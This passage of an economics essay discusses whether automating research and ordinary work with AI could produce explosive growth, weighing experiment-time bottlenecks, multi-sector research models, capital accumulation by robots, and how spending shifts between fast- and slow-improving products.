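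Bayesian Investor is right that the answer depends mainly on when machines can do the remaining work, but also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is true only if more machines can strengthen the links that are left. Robots could build more clinics and look after more mice, but if new products still depended on three-year trials, those trials would be a weak link even with no human labour involved.

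### Progress that spreads between fields

A model with one kind of research leaves out how advances in one field speed up research in others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include this effect by modeling several research sectors. In their model, higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors is enough to produce a singularity within six years.

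A simplified example, which is not the paper's model, shows why several sectors can accelerate together when none could alone. Suppose AI does all the research on software and computer chips, and each doubling of research input eventually gives 0.8 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.3 of a doubling in chip efficiency. Both numbers are below 1, so progress in either field would slow if the other stood still. But better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers the world can run. Each doubling of research input therefore leads to 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 further doublings, and progress accelerates. If higher economic output also pays for more chips, the sum is larger.

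Growth can become infinite within six years only if rounds of research can become arbitrarily short, as Ord's argument about generation times shows. So the simulation can't include a fixed minimum time for experiments. Adding one in just one sector could change the result. Suppose each new chip design has to wait for a trial production run, which limits growth in chip efficiency to 50% a year. In the simplified example, software progress would then stop accelerating because it depends on chips, even though software research runs no slow trials itself. Software would settle at about a fivefold improvement a year, which is four times as many doublings as for chips.

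The same limit on chips would not stop the acceleration if software could sustain it alone, with a return above 1 instead of 0.8. A return above 1 is the condition for a software intelligence explosion, and the evidence for it is inconclusive. Software experiments might also take some minimum time.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. This addresses the concern about tasks people still do, which is also the concern in Jones and Tonetti's model, but not the time spent waiting for experiments, since even a fully automated chip laboratory would have to wait for its trial runs.

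### More of what already exists

The models above treat new ideas as the main driver of growth. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most growth will instead come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy. It starts with the sources of American growth between 1988 and 2022, when output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share |
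|---|---|---|
| More machines, buildings and other capital per worker | about 1.0 | about half |
| Private research and development | 0.2 | 10% |
| Public research | 0.2 | 10% |
| Better management, learning on the job, spread of known methods and other productivity gains | 0.4 | 20% |
| The rest | about 0.1 | about 5% |

On these figures, research accounts for only a fifth of growth. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research, roughly in proportion to what each contributes to growth. Epoch AI estimates that 1% more labour across the economy raises output by about 0.6%, around five times as much as 1% more research does. AI that can do any job would therefore add more value in offices, shops and building sites than in laboratories.

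This kind of growth needs few new trials. In the economy that Jones and Tonetti assume, capital is worth two and a half years of output and 5% of it wears out each year. Investing 20% of output makes the capital stock grow by

0.20 / 2.5 − 0.05 = 3% a year

Today, investing much more would raise growth only for a while, since each worker can use only so many machines. If robots and AI systems did all the work, more of them could be built to run each new machine. Investing half of output would then make the economy grow by 0.50/2.5 − 0.05 = 15% a year, doubling its size every five years without any improvement in technology. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude in their survey that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, whereas automating research might not do so by itself.

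Slow but steady progress in technology would then be enough to keep the growth rate rising. If better technology made each unit of capital 5% more productive every year, growth in this example would rise from 15% to 28% after ten years and 48% after twenty. Even with the limit on experiments holding technological progress to 5% a year, growth would keep rising until something else stopped it, such as a shortage of land or energy, or the time it takes to build a factory.

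Developing the robots would take many rounds of trials, so the limit on experiments could delay the start of this kind of growth. But once the robots existed, companies could build billions to the same design.

Epoch AI also argues that research is hard to automate, so ordinary jobs will be automated first. It judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, but for only one of the five most important. An AI that could do all 14 could also do most other jobs. This order is plausible for laboratory science, but much less so for AI research, where AI systems already write most of the code at a leading company.

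One reply is that the accounting attributes to machines growth that began with research. A company that buys a new kind of robot adds to its capital, but only because somebody invented the robot. In the standard theory of growth, better technology leads companies to invest more. If 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%, a 1% rise in total factor productivity raises output per worker by 1/0.6, or about 1.7%, once companies have bought the machines it makes worth buying. Counting this extra investment raises the contribution of research from 0.4 to about 0.7 percentage points a year, or 35% of growth.

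Epoch AI also considers the objection that research may have larger benefits than those measured, because other firms copy its results. If research caused all the growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assumed, its share of growth, including the extra investment, would be about 70%. Epoch AI thinks this assumption goes too far, since productivity differs between places and periods for many other reasons. The evidence therefore supports a share between about a fifth and somewhat more than half.

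Jones and Tonetti's history also suggests that copying existing machines did little by itself. They estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks, even with the machines already in use improving as quickly as they did. People had to find ways to automate new tasks, which often took research. But this evidence applies less to a world with general-purpose robots, because a robot that can do every task leaves no new tasks to automate.

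Some kinds of growth depend on experiments more than others. An economy could produce ten times as many houses, meals and cars with known technology. Ten times as many clinics would treat more patients, but a cure for Alzheimer's disease would still require experiments.

### When fast and slow fields share an economy

If a round of experiments takes a day in some fields and years in others, their products will improve at very different rates. The effect on total growth depends on how people change their spending. Suppose half of all spending goes to products whose productivity grows by 30% a year, and half to products whose productivity grows by 1%. If workers and machines can move freely between the two, the fast products become steadily cheaper relative to the slow ones.

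| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Products hard to replace with one another (ρ = −1)** | | | |
| Share of spending on slow products | 50% | 78% | 93% |
| Total growth | 15% a year | 7% a year | 3% a year |
| **Products easy to replace with one another (ρ = 0.5)** | | | |
| Share of spending on slow products | 50% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Total growth | 15% a year | 28% a year | 30% a year |

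When the products are hard to replace, people buy more of the cheap ones but spend a smaller share of their income on them. Most spending moves to products from the slow fields, and total growth falls towards 1% a year even though the fast fields keep improving at the same rate. When the products are easy to replace, people switch to the cheap ones, and the slow fields have little effect on total growth.

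Both kinds of product exist. A video call can replace some business trips, but software cannot replace a place to live, however cheap it gets. Computing has so far been closer to the first case. Charles Jones points out that a phone now holds 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, yet the share of information technology in American output has stayed below 5%, because falling prices cancelled out most of the growth in use. A superhuman AI might offer much better replacements than computers have so far, such as advice that prevents an illness instead of a new drug to treat it.

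Research spending might move in the opposite direction to consumers' spending, at least at first. Companies would have good reason to invest in fields with short cycles, where they could recover their money within months. Investors already favour research on cancers where early markers show whether a treatment works. Rapid growth would probably strengthen this preference by raising interest rates. A payment of $1 million in ten years is worth about $740,000 today at an interest rate of 3%, but only about $250,000 at 15%. A payment in six months loses little value at either rate. Private investors might therefore be reluctant to fund ten-year trials just when the economy was growing fastest.

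But success in the slow fields would also become more valuable. In the table's first case, after twenty years, a 10% improvement in the slow products would raise total output by about 9%, while the same improvement in the fast ones would add less than 1%. People with plenty of everything else might pay a great deal for an extra year of good health. And since AI researchers would be cheap, the fast fields would not need to take researchers from the slow ones, and the two would compete mainly for laboratories, chips and money.

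An early marker that shortened a ten-year trial to two years would also make the trial much easier to finance at high interest rates. But checking the marker could take ten years, so a company that waited for slow products to become valuable would start the check late. Governments could start earlier because they can pay for results that no company would wait for.

Economic output may also be a poor measure of the harm slow experiments do to people. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Charles Jones's work, raises the possibility that better health will matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. An economy could double every five years by building more of what it already had, while patients with slowly progressing diseases waited as long for a treatment as they would have without that growth.
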